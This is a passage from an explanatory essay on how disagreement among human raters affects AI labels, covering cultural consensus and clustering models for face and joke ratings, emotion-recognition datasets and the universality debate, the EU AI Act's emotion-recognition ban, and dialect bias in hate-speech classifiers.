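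A failed test is also easy to misread. Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews in which people from a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and whether they needed hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so the answers clearly passed the test. For hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores. The researchers concluded that these people shared no coherent beliefs about hot and cold medicine.

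Mueller and Veinott reanalysed the same answers with a mixture model, which allows several answer keys. The procedure assigns people to groups at random, works out each group's most likely answers, moves each person to the group that fits best, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A penalty for each extra group stops the model from splitting people endlessly. The model found one group for the contagion questions but two for the hot-and-cold questions. The two groups agreed on the treatment of 13 diseases. On the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot medicine for contagious diseases and cold for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. The correlation between contagion and hot treatment was 0.79 in the first group and −0.85 in the second.

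Mueller and Veinott calculated these correlations only for diseases on which the groups disagreed, which largely explains the opposite signs. If one group's answers follow a rule on those diseases, the other's will almost have to follow the opposite rule. But that selection did not require either group's answers to follow contagion so closely. The finding needs repeating because the study had only 23 people. Still, it is a plausible case in which people may have held two rival beliefs but the one-key method detected no shared beliefs.

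Agreement about faces looks closer to agreement about the hot-cold beliefs than to agreement about contagion. Romney and colleagues suggest that the theory probably doesn't apply if the average correlation between two raters is much below 0.3. That average was 0.69 for contagion and 0.13 for hot and cold. Hester and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.15 between two people's ratings of faces, once general tendencies to score high or low are removed. The comparison is rough, since one study used yes-or-no answers and the other a scale, but it gives a reason to doubt that a single answer key describes how people see faces.

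### Predicting a key from features

Even with several keys, the classic theory can't supply labels for an AI system, because each key is a list of answers and has none for a face or joke that nobody has rated. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) replace the list with an equation that predicts each answer from features of the item. They had tried an earlier version on faces in a 2022 workshop paper, *Cultural alignment of machine-vision representations*. Both papers use the ratings from One Million Impressions, which Suchow helped collect.

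The features come from neural networks that other researchers had already trained. A face has the 512 numbers that StyleGAN2 uses to draw it. A joke has 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a language model, and the name of a leader, a food or a risk has 300 from word2vec, which places words with similar uses close together. If φₖ stands for the features of item k and ωᵥ for the weights of cluster v, then the cluster's shared answer is

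Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ

This is the same kind of weighted sum that Peterson and colleagues used to predict average ratings, except that each cluster has its own weights. A broad jaw might therefore raise the predicted trustworthiness rating in one cluster and lower it in another.

A rater's private reaction to an item, which Gürkan and Suchow call the latent appraisal, is the shared answer of the rater's own cluster plus an error:

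Yᵢₖ = Tᵥₖ + εᵢₖ

The error is normally distributed around zero. Its standard deviation is

σᵢₖ = λₖ / Eᵢ

where λₖ is the difficulty of the item and Eᵢ the competence of the rater. Ambiguous items spread people's reactions out, and competent raters stay close to their cluster's key. Competence here has no upper limit, unlike the share of known answers in the 1986 version.

Finally, the rater turns the reaction into a mark on a slider. The model rescales the mark, Xᵢₖ, to lie between 0 and 1 and stretches it with the logit function, ln(X / (1 − X)), which has no upper or lower bound. Then

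logit(Xᵢₖ) = aᵢYᵢₖ + bᵢ

The shift bias, bᵢ, moves all of a person's marks up or down. The scale bias, aᵢ, pushes them towards the ends of the slider or towards the middle. If a cluster's key places two faces at 70 and 30 out of 100, a rater with no error and no bias (a = 1, b = 0) gives them 70 and 30. A rater with a shift of 1 gives 86 and 54, and one with a scale of 2 gives 84 and 16. All three raters have the same view of the faces and differ only in how they use the slider, so the model doesn't need separate clusters for them. Hester and colleagues measured a tendency to score all faces high or low, which the shift bias can absorb.

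The number of clusters remains to be settled. Gürkan and Suchow use a Dirichlet process, a way of dividing people among a potentially endless list of clusters. The standard picture is of breaking a stick. The first cluster gets a random fraction, β₁, of a stick of length 1, the second gets a fraction of what is left, and so on:

wᵣ = βᵣ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βᵣ₋₁)

The length wᵣ is the chance, before seeing any ratings, that a person belongs to cluster r. A number α controls how large the pieces tend to be. If α is 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, so the first three pieces have expected lengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If α is 4, each break takes a fifth on average, and the expected lengths are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, which leaves much more of the stick for further clusters. The ratings then determine how many clusters have members, and more varied ratings tend to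 fill more clusters. Gürkan and Suchow limit the number of clusters to keep the computation manageable.

They also describe a faster approximation. In the example with six raters, everyone starts in one cluster, whose key comes out as P. The procedure finds the person with the lowest competence, in this case a Q rater with a competence of 0. If that is below a chosen threshold, say 0.5, it opens a new cluster and uses this person's answers as the new key. Everyone then moves to the cluster whose key they match best, so the second Q rater joins the first. The procedure recalculates the keys and stops, because everyone now fits perfectly, with P and Q as separate keys. A threshold below zero would have left all six people in one cluster, so the researcher's choice of threshold partly determines how many "cultures" there are.

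### Tests on 40 datasets

Of the 40 datasets in the 2023 paper, 33 contain ratings of faces, each for a different attribute. The rest cover leadership, humour, the healthiness of food according to lay people and experts, and three kinds of risk. For most datasets, Gürkan and Suchow trained the model on about 80% of the items and tested it on the remaining items. They report R², the share of the variation in individual ratings that the model explains.

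The classic theory scored close to zero, as expected, because it cannot generalise to new items. It is more useful to compare two versions of the new model. Both include features, competences and slider biases, but one allows a single key and the other allows several. Average R² rose from 0.33 with one key to 0.41 with several, and the typical error fell from 22 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. The version with several keys had a higher R² in 38 of the 40 datasets and a smaller error in 32.

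The gains were very uneven:

| Judgement | R², one key | R², several keys | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has long hair | 0.26 | 0.55 | 7 | 1.44 |
| Looks White | 0.38 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Looks like me | 0.35 | 0.49 | 3 | 1.57 |
| Looks dominant | 0.33 | 0.41 | 7 | 1.46 |
| Looks trustworthy | 0.29 | 0.34 | 8 | 2.11 |
| Effective leader | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 | 2.23 |
| Age | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.03 |
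| Healthy food (experts) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Funny joke | 0.27 | 0.27 | 12 | 2.69 |

Entropy describes how evenly raters are spread across clusters. It is 0 if everyone is in one cluster, 1 if two clusters have equal numbers, and 3 if eight do.

"Looks like me" improved because a model with several answer keys no longer has to compare every face with one typical rater. As Gürkan and Suchow explain in the workshop paper, it can group people who have similar ideas of which faces look like their own.

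The largest gain, for long hair, is harder to explain because hair length is nearly a matter of fact. Some raters may have judged length by different standards for men and women, or misunderstood the slider. The next largest gains were for how White, Asian or Black a face looks. Gains were much smaller for the attributes that an employer or a voter might misuse, such as trustworthiness (0.05) and attractiveness (0.04). If the clusters mainly reflected cultural differences in how people judge character, we would expect the opposite order.

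Finding more clusters doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In the humour dataset, the model divided 5,000 people who had rated jokes online into 12 clusters, more than in any other dataset, but predicted their ratings no better than with one cluster. Among the 19 food experts, an entropy of 0.74 corresponds to a split into groups of 15 and 4, which didn't improve R² either.

Gürkan and Suchow stress that none of the 40 datasets was best fitted by a single cluster. This is a weak result, because a cluster counts even if it has only one member. For age, an entropy of 0.03 means that the second cluster held about three raters in a thousand, who may have been careless. Whether most raters belong to the same cluster is a better indication of disagreement, and in 23 datasets at least half did. The majority was strongest for judgements such as age, skin colour and hair colour, but also for the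 healthiness of food. Raters were much more divided on trustworthiness, spread about as widely as they would be over four equal clusters.

For leadership, most of the improvement over ridge regression came from modelling individual raters. In this dataset, 210 people rated 293 individuals, some of them leaders. Ridge regression, which treats all raters alike, reached an R² of 0.13. Adding competence, item difficulty and slider biases, still with one set of shared answers, raised it to 0.31. Allowing several sets added only 0.04. Much of the apparent disagreement about leaders therefore seems to come from differences in raters' care, familiarity and use of the scale.

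### A cluster is not yet a culture

Gürkan and Suchow call their clusters "cultures". The ratings show only that the people in a cluster gave similar answers, and several findings suggest that the clusters don't correspond to groups that exist outside the model.

The number of clusters depends heavily on details of the model. In 2022, Gürkan and Suchow found between 4 and 29 clusters for each face attribute. In 2023, using the same collection of ratings, they found between 2 and 8. The later paper used different starting assumptions about how raters vary and took 20,000 samples to fit the model, compared with 1,000 in the earlier paper. The later estimates are probably better, but if the clusters reflected real divisions among raters, their number should not fall so much when the settings change.

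The leadership data show the same sensitivity. Gürkan and Suchow removed parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed. The full model produced six or seven clusters, compared with ten when everyone's competence was held constant, two when the shift bias was held constant, and one when the scale bias was held constant. We might have expected more clusters in the last case, since a model that can't adjust for people who favour the ends of the slider should need extra clusters to describe them. Gürkan and Suchow interpret the result as a sign that allowing for scale use helps to reveal group differences. It could equally mean that the groups appear only under one particular description of how people use a slider. R² doesn't show which interpretation is right, as it fell only from 0.35 to 0.31 with a single cluster.

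When Gürkan and Suchow plotted the make-up of each leadership cluster, they found that demographics didn't clearly explain who was in which cluster here either. They suggest that social media and personal networks expose people to views that cut across demographic categories, but the ratings can't be used to test this idea. The 210 people fell into about seven clusters of 30 members on average, which is too few to reveal any but large demographic differences. The result fits Higashi's finding that a person's taste in faces is a poor guide to their background. Clusters in other datasets could still follow race or religion.

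The model may also divide a population that has no distinct groups. A model that can only describe people by assigning them to clusters would split a continuous range of tastes, like the one Higashi found for artworks, into groups, and might split it into more groups as the data grew. The clusters would then improve predictions without marking any real division, much as clothing sizes are useful although people's heights vary continuously.

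The model also assigns each person to exactly one cluster, though Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that cultures overlap, that people follow different norms in different settings, and that their allegiances change. They fitted each dataset separately, so the model does not link the eight clusters for trustworthiness to the five for how smart a face looks. A shared culture should show up in more than one kind of judgement, but separate fits can't reveal whether it does. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) uses the same Dirichlet process to infer how many "cultures" lie behind people's judgements of AI, and the same caution applies to its use of the word.

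Some anthropologists object more fundamentally to inferring culture from agreement. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, argues that a belief is cultural if people learned it from others, however many hold it. By that definition, agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be cultural. Beliefs about "hot" and "cold" foods have spread from person to person since Hippocrates, yet they often fail the consensus test. Americans have no such tradition, but in one experiment they sorted foods into hot and cold about as consistently as people who have one, apparently by thinking of spiciness and serving temperature. People can also agree on which faces look happy without having learned it from each other.

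Aunger tested the stability of inferred answer keys using interviews about forbidden foods with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Different random samples from a single ethnic group produced keys that differed almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Aunger admits to handling the data in ways that users of the method would consider irregular, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But the concern applies more strongly to AI datasets, because their raters are often whoever accepted the task, and no model can identify a shared standard if nobody who holds it was among the raters.

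A developer could still use the clusters to make predictions without deciding what they are, but it would be hard to place a new user in the right one. If demographics don't reveal a person's cluster, the system needs that person's own ratings, and probably many of them. In One Million Impressions, the model could learn from about 80 ratings per session. When Gürkan and Suchow trained the leadership model on only 10% of the items, or about 29 of the 293 individuals, R² was 0.17 with several keys and 0.15 with one.

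## Reading emotion from faces

Researchers need many separate answers from each rater to look for several answer keys, but emotion-recognition research usually has much less data. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks typically score a model against a single emotion label per video. That label records what raters saw in the face. What the person felt is a fact, like their age, but the raters had no access to it. The label is therefore a social judgement about an expression and, like an impression of trustworthiness, may depend on the rater.

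### Seven words and a vote

The usual list of emotions is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed that people everywhere share facial expressions for these six. *Labels and Emotions*, a history of the field, argues that this kind of psychology suited machine learning well because both relied on emotion labels and pictures of faces.

DFEW, a widely used collection of 16,372 short video clips, adds "neutral" to Ekman's six emotions. Ten raters voted on each clip, and at least six chose the same emotion for 12,059 clips. The standard test leaves out the other 26%, on which raters disagreed most. Even among the 11,697 clips in the test, all ten raters agreed on only 27%.

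Many of these datasets show mostly Western and East Asian people, a different fault that Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) set out to correct in *Beyond Universality*. Their dataset, GCC-FER, has 23,934 clips of people in four groups, which they call African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. They took the Caucasian and East Asian clips from DFEW and collected the others from YouTube. Four trained raters, supervised by a psychologist, labelled the expressions with the same seven words, and the team then excluded clips on which the raters disagreed.

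The team's agreement statistics give a rough idea of how much this removed. Fleiss' kappa, κ, compares the share of rater pairs who agree, P, with the share who would agree by chance, C:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

For the African clips, κ was 0.64. If the raters used the seven words about as often as they appear in the finished dataset, C is 0.22 and P is about 0.72, so two raters typically chose the same emotion for about 72% of clips. A rule that drops any clip with a dissenter would then have removed between 28% and 57% of the African clips. The figure is 28% if all four raters gave different answers whenever they split. It is 57% if every split was three against one, because three of the six possible pairs still agree in that case. Singh and colleagues don't define disagreement, and a looser rule like DFEW's would have removed fewer clips.

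Many of the clips the filter removed were probably just ambiguous, but it would also have removed any that viewers from two cultures read differently. So a dataset meant for studying culture may have lost some of its most useful clips before anyone trained a model on it.

"Culture" in GCC-FER also has a narrow meaning, based on how the person on screen looks. Two annotators and a program called DeepFace each sorted the people in the clips into the four groups by appearance, and the team kept a clip if two of the three agreed. A Black Londoner and a farmer in Ethiopia would both count as "African". The emotion labels depend on who is watching, but Singh and colleagues describe the raters' training and not their backgrounds.

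Their model uses these categories to adjust its reading of a face. It first turns a clip into 768 numbers, f, then stretches and shifts each of them by amounts specific to the group, c:

f′ = a꜀ ⊙ f + b꜀

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. On GCC-FER, this raised average recall (the share of clips the model gets right for each emotion, averaged over the seven) from 54.2% to 61.7%. Not all of such a gain comes from knowing the group. On DFEW, one adjustment shared by everybody raised average recall from 53.1% to 58.9%, and separate adjustments for each group raised it to 63.9%. More than half of the improvement there needed no information about culture at all.

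The separate adjustments can help if groups move their faces differently or if their clips differ in other ways, such as lighting. They cannot represent two groups of viewers who see different emotions in the same face, because only one answer counts as correct for each clip.

### The dispute over universal expressions

Giving each face a single emotion label would be a reasonable shortcut if people everywhere gave expressions the same meaning. Psychologists have debated for decades whether they do, partly because the question combines three others: whether people in the same situation make the same face, whether viewers read a face in the same way, and whether the person feels the emotion that viewers see.

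In the classic experiment, people look at photographs of posed faces and pick the best match from a list of emotion words. According to an article on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, about 85% of Westerners choose the expected word, and the rate is lower in Eastern cultures. Barrett, a psychologist and prominent critic of the idea that expressions are universal, argues that the evidence for it no longer holds when experimenters change the task slightly. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, agree that a fixed list tends to inflate accuracy. When people describe a face in their own words, accuracy falls and cultures seem to differ more. Raters who label faces for AI datasets also choose from a fixed list, so some of their agreement may come from the list.

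*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports repeated findings that East Asians recognise fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Westerners do. "Accurately" here means giving the answer the test expects. If the standard photographs show Western expressions of fear, the test counts another group's different reading as a mistake.

*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes an experiment in which Jack and colleagues (2012) used moving faces instead of the standard photographs. They showed 15 European and 15 Chinese participants faces in which different combinations of muscles contracted, and used the responses to reconstruct how each group pictured the six emotions. The Europeans' pictures relied more on the mouth and lower face, and each emotion had its own set of muscle movements. The Chinese participants' pictures relied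 more on the eyes, were less consistent, and overlapped between emotions. If these results hold generally, the six categories fit Europeans better than Chinese people. But 15 people per group is a small sample, and the experiment measured what people expect an expression to look like, which may differ from the faces they make.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), raised three objections to inferring emotions from faces. People who feel an emotion often don't make the expected face (limited reliability). The same face can go with several emotions, or with none (lack of specificity). Researchers haven't done enough to establish how culture and context change the relationship between emotions and faces (limited generalisability).

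The largest study on the other side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, by Cowen and Keltner (2020) with colleagues at Google. The team used neural networks to examine six million online videos from 144 countries, rather than asking people about photographs. One network labelled the facial expressions and another identified the context, such as a wedding, a practical joke or a fireworks display. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each of 16 expressions correlated with each context, using 653 contexts in the first experiment. They then correlated these results between regions and found that the regions shared about 70% of the pattern. Expressions labelled "awe" went with fireworks, and those labelled "triumph" went with sporting events.

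The context network might have been responding to the faces, which would make the result circular. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, describe the team's test for this. The team analysed three million of the videos with a network that processed the images, and another three million with one that processed only titles and descriptions. The second analysis gave similar but slightly weaker results.

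According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the first network learned from 273,599 ratings that English speakers in India gave to 186,744 clips. The more serious objection, from Barrett, is that these raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words, such as "anger", instead of descriptions, such as "scowl".

Changing the labels would not affect the 70%. If Indian raters call a movement "triumph" and Brazilians would call it "relief", the network still finds the same movement at sporting events in both regions. But the network can only pick up distinctions that its raters made. Suppose people in Japan use two slightly different smiles on different occasions, and raters in India label both "joy". That difference is lost before the analysis starts, and Japan looks more like the other regions than it is. The team's check for bias couldn't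 reveal this, because it tested whether the network performed equally well on faces from different demographic groups, not whether raters from those groups would have chosen the same labels.

Cowen acknowledges the limits of the study's design, telling Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". The study is good evidence that people around the world make broadly similar faces on similar occasions. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people produce expressions and also concluded that production is largely universal, with some cultural variation. In one of these studies, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students, unlike the Americans, masked their feelings by smiling. A rater who saw only the Japanese students' faces might well have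 labelled them "happy".

### What an expression means in six countries

Whether a shared label is fair depends on how people in different countries read the same face. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this directly, using 4,659 photographs of expressions and 5,833 participants in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each participant looked at a photograph, imitated the expression in front of a webcam, and chose from 48 terms for emotions and mental states, rating the strength of each chosen term from 0 to 100. The terms were in Chinese in China, Amharic in Ethiopia, Spanish in Venezuela and English elsewhere. On average, about 15 people in each country judged each photograph. Another 7,957 people then rated the imitations made in their own country.

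Raters who see a photograph of an old man at a funeral may answer "sadness" because of his age or his black suit. The imitations avoid this problem because dozens of people of different ages and backgrounds copy his expression at their desks, so only the expression stays the same.

Brooks and colleagues trained a neural network to look at one imitation of a facial expression and predict 288 numbers, the average rating on each of the 48 terms in each of the six countries. The correct answers were the same whether a Venezuelan or an Ethiopian imitated a given expression, so the network could not succeed by guessing someone's nationality from their looks. The researchers also did not tell the network which words were translations of each other, so it could have learned that a facial movement means "joy" in one country and "sadness" in another, even where both use English.

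They then ran the network on the original photographs, which it had not seen in training, and looked for patterns of movement whose predicted meanings matched people's actual ratings in at least one country. They found 28 such patterns, or dimensions, and counted 21 of them as largely universal:

| How the six countries compared | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Same word or its direct translation in all six | Anger, boredom, concentration, disgust, fear, joy, pain, sadness, sexual desire, positive surprise, tiredness, triumph |
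| Closely related words | Contemplation or doubt, love or romance, satisfaction or contentment, negative surprise (in Amharic, a word close to "awe") |
| Similar in all six, but not statistically significant in Ethiopia | Calmness, confusion, disappointment, distress, interest |
| Subtle differences | Three, including "awkwardness" and "determination" |
| Stronger differences | Four |

People in three countries called one facial expression awkward, but it meant "determination" in Ethiopia and "craving" in Venezuela. Another expression suggested determination to people in three countries and anger or joy to people elsewhere. People in most countries linked a third to calmness and satisfaction, but in Ethiopia it meant "realization". Participants everywhere imitated these faces in much the same way, so they differed in how they interpreted the movements, not in whether they could see or copy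 them.

Ekman's six emotions all appear among the 21 shared dimensions. This partly justifies the short list used by DFEW and GCC-FER, since its words are among those that people in different countries apply most similarly. But a rater who sees determination in a clip and has only seven words to choose from must pick something else, perhaps "angry" or "neutral". Raters in different countries may pick different substitutes, and the finished labels will not show which were substitutes and which fit the face well.

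Across all 28 dimensions, the researchers found that the average pattern of words accounted for 63% of the variation in individual countries' patterns (r = 0.80). This figure overstates how much the countries agree if, as the description suggests, each country's own data were part of the average. Six countries with uncorrelated patterns would then still each correlate with the average at 1 / √6, or 0.41, so the average would account for 17% of the variation in each country's pattern instead of none. On the same assumption, 63% implies a correlation of only about 0.56 between two typical countries.

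Some of the remaining 37% comes from imperfect translation and sampling error rather than culture, as Brooks and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were also very uneven. The counts by country add up to 6,280, somewhat more than the reported total, and three quarters of these people were in the United States or South Africa. Only 149 were in Ethiopia, along with 78 of the second group of raters. These small samples may explain why five dimensions missed statistical significance there, and perhaps why Ethiopia is so often the exception.

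The network also applies the single-label method within each country. For example, it learns one average per term for all of India, so it can't represent an Indian minority that reads a face differently. The 63% figure also doesn't measure how much two people in the same city disagree.

Several of the researchers, including Brooks and Cowen, work for Hume AI, which sells models for interpreting human expression. Its page *About the Science* describes how the company turned its published research into products, including a model of facial expressions. Hume AI has an interest in finding that expressions carry rich and widely shared meanings, although the same page warns that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind". The team published its summary data and analysis code, so others can check the result, and the finding that seven dimensions vary between countries doesn't obviously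 help sales.

### Errors that some raters share

A model can also disagree with the label because it gives an answer that some raters chose but the majority vote discarded. Suppose six raters call a clip neutral and four call it sad. A model that answers "sad" and one that answers "angry" both score zero, although four raters chose sad and none chose angry. Pandey and colleagues call the "sad" answer a human-supported error. They measured how common such errors are by testing two general-purpose models that can process video, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4, on the DFEW clips.

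On clips where raters disagreed, 61.7% of Qwen3-VL's errors matched an emotion that at least one rater had chosen. Some matches would happen by chance, particularly if the model and the raters often confuse the same two emotions. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and number of majority votes. This kept the model's usual confusions but removed their link to individual clips. The match rate fell to 43.1%. For Gemma 4, it fell from 64.3% to 50.8%. The models were therefore responding to something in the individual clips that some people had also seen.

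When nine raters agreed and one did not, a version of Qwen3-VL trained on DFEW's majority labels matched the dissenter in 45% of its errors, compared with 26% after shuffling. The model could not have beaten the shuffled rate if single dissenting votes were only random mistakes.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which answers count as correct. The figures below cover all 11,697 test clips. The middle row follows from the match rates that Pandey and colleagues report for emotions with at least two votes.

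| An answer is correct if it matches | Qwen3-VL without training on DFEW | Qwen3-VL after training on DFEW |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 58.1% | 75.4% |
| Any emotion with at least two votes | About 70% | About 85% |
| Any emotion with at least one vote | 80.0% | 91.1% |

The scoring in the bottom row is too generous, because almost any answer would be correct for a clip on which the votes were widely scattered. The scoring in the top row is too strict, because even the human raters would often fail it. On clips with a six-to-four split, a rater picked at random from the ten matches the majority label only 60% of the time. The trained model's average recall was 52% on these clips, compared with 82% on unanimous clips, but a human rater would not score much higher than 52%. Removing disputed clips from a dataset will therefore tend to raise models' scores without improving the models.

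Pandey and colleagues didn't examine the cultural backgrounds of the raters or of the people in the clips, so their results can't separate group differences from personal ones. Publishing the raters' votes, as DFEW's creators did, at least lets readers see the disagreement.

### The European rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education. In *Recital 44*, part of the Act's introductory text, lawmakers justify the ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They also list the same three shortcomings as Barrett and colleagues' review: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

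Cultural variation is only part of this case. A developer could address it by predicting separately how people in each country read a face, as Brooks and colleagues' network does. That would not help an employee who scowls in anger one day and in concentration the next. The lawmakers also point to the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a wrong reading could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

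The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the ban covers hiring and university admissions as well as offices and classrooms, but applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text. Systems for medical or safety purposes are also exempt, though the Commission's guidelines do not extend this exception to monitoring stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an employer may use a camera to detect when a pilot is tired.

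The Act also distinguishes between a facial movement and its meaning. A system that detects a smile or a frown counts as an emotion-recognition system only if it uses the expression to identify or infer an emotion. Barrett drew a similar distinction between labelling a face "scowl" and labelling it "anger".

Elsewhere, emotion recognition remains legal but counts as high-risk, and the Act separately requires anyone who uses it to inform the people exposed to it. The high-risk rules and this duty to inform were both originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for such uses until as late as December 2027. The workplace ban does not stop a shop from using cameras to read its customers' moods, but under the Commission's guidelines the shop must make sure the system doesn't track its employees.

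## Deciding what counts as hate speech

Social media platforms also rely on a single label for each post when they use software to find posts to remove. The software is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". It learns from posts labelled by raters, who often don't know who wrote them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that such classifiers were much more likely to flag tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, than other tweets.

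### From a rater's screen to a removed post

Sap and colleagues started with two widely used collections of tweets. In the smaller one, at least three crowdworkers judged each of about 25,000 tweets, and they labelled it "hate speech", "offensive" or neither by majority vote. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). In the larger collection, with 100,000 tweets and five raters for each, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

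They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of White Americans. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Raters had labelled 77% of the collection offensive, and an even higher share of its tweets in African American English, so a classifier that flagged almost all of those tweets would usually match the raters' labels. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect.

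These false alarm rates are higher than ordinary users would experience, because the tweets in the first collection were found by searching for a list of hate-speech terms. In a general sample, the classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. Among tweets by people who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. These comparisons assume that tweets are equally offensive on average across dialects. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it.

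In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API, a tool from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. A rater who doesn't know the dialect may take the phrase for an insult, and if two out of three raters do, the sentence is labelled "offensive". A classifier trained on many such labels treats the wording as a sign of offence. A platform that removes posts above a certain score will then remove other posts with the same wording, including some that no rater would have objected to.

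To find out whether the raters contributed to the bias, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of raters in the first group said the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Raters in the third group were also less likely than those in the first to say the tweet offended them personally (18.0% against 26.9%). The second group's smaller drop on this question was not statistically significant.

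Every group read the same text, so part of the label came from what raters assumed about the author. Why the extra information changed their answers is less clear. They may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Since 75% of the raters were White, the experiment also doesn't show which group's answers were closest to those of the dialect's speakers.

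Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the bias in all of them, so it is not limited to these two collections. Raters' beliefs also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts with different raters' answers and found that the scores were closer to the answers of raters with more racist beliefs.

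Another explanation puts less weight on raters' standards. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that classifiers respond to vocabulary instead of what a message does. They cite tests of four models on harmless sentences containing slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The models classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly, but were almost perfect on harmless sentences with ordinary swear words. Presumably their training data included many examples of friendly swearing and few of friendly slurs. The two explanations are compatible, since a classifier that relies on vocabulary still learns from someone's labels which words to treat as offensive.

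### Offence in eight world regions

Raters in these studies mostly disagreed with others in the same country. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared raters across countries in *D3CODE*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments from online discussions, using a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. At least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset. Everyone also answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination).

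The same team analysed the ratings further in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024). On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The differences between regions remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. Language might explain some of the differences, since all the comments were in English. But raters in the East Asian group chose "I do not understand this message" for only 2% of comments, compared with 6% in Oceania. Admitted confusion therefore doesn't explain the low East Asian scores, although some raters may have missed insults without realising it.

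Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, far more than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). Country and region together explained 3.6%, close to the 3.2% that Hester and colleagues found for impressions of faces. These shares describe how strict people are overall, which makes no difference to a system that ranks faces. It does affect moderation, because a moderation system removes whatever exceeds a threshold. A model trained on strict raters will therefore remove more posts than one trained on lenient raters.

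The figures support a weaker claim than Davani and colleagues' conclusion that people's moral values matter far more than where they live. The 39.5% covers every lasting difference in strictness between individuals, including how they use the scale, and moral values account for an unknown part of it. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05. The estimated effect of a country's average score on care was larger, at 0.27, but it was not statistically significant because there were only 21 countries.

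Regions may also disagree about particular comments, even if they are equally strict overall. One comment complained about transgender athletes. The majority found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. A single comment is weak evidence, because the majority in a region could be two people out of three. If every rater had been equally likely to say yes or no, the eight regions would still have split four against four 27% of the time. Across many comments, which give firmer evidence, regions disagreed most about those that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

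People in the same region did not agree much either. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, raters scored between 0.09 and 0.14 with others in their region, and between 0.09 and 0.11 with people elsewhere. The researchers had chosen many comments that earlier raters disagreed about, which lowers all these figures. Still, a person's region does not predict well what they will find offensive.

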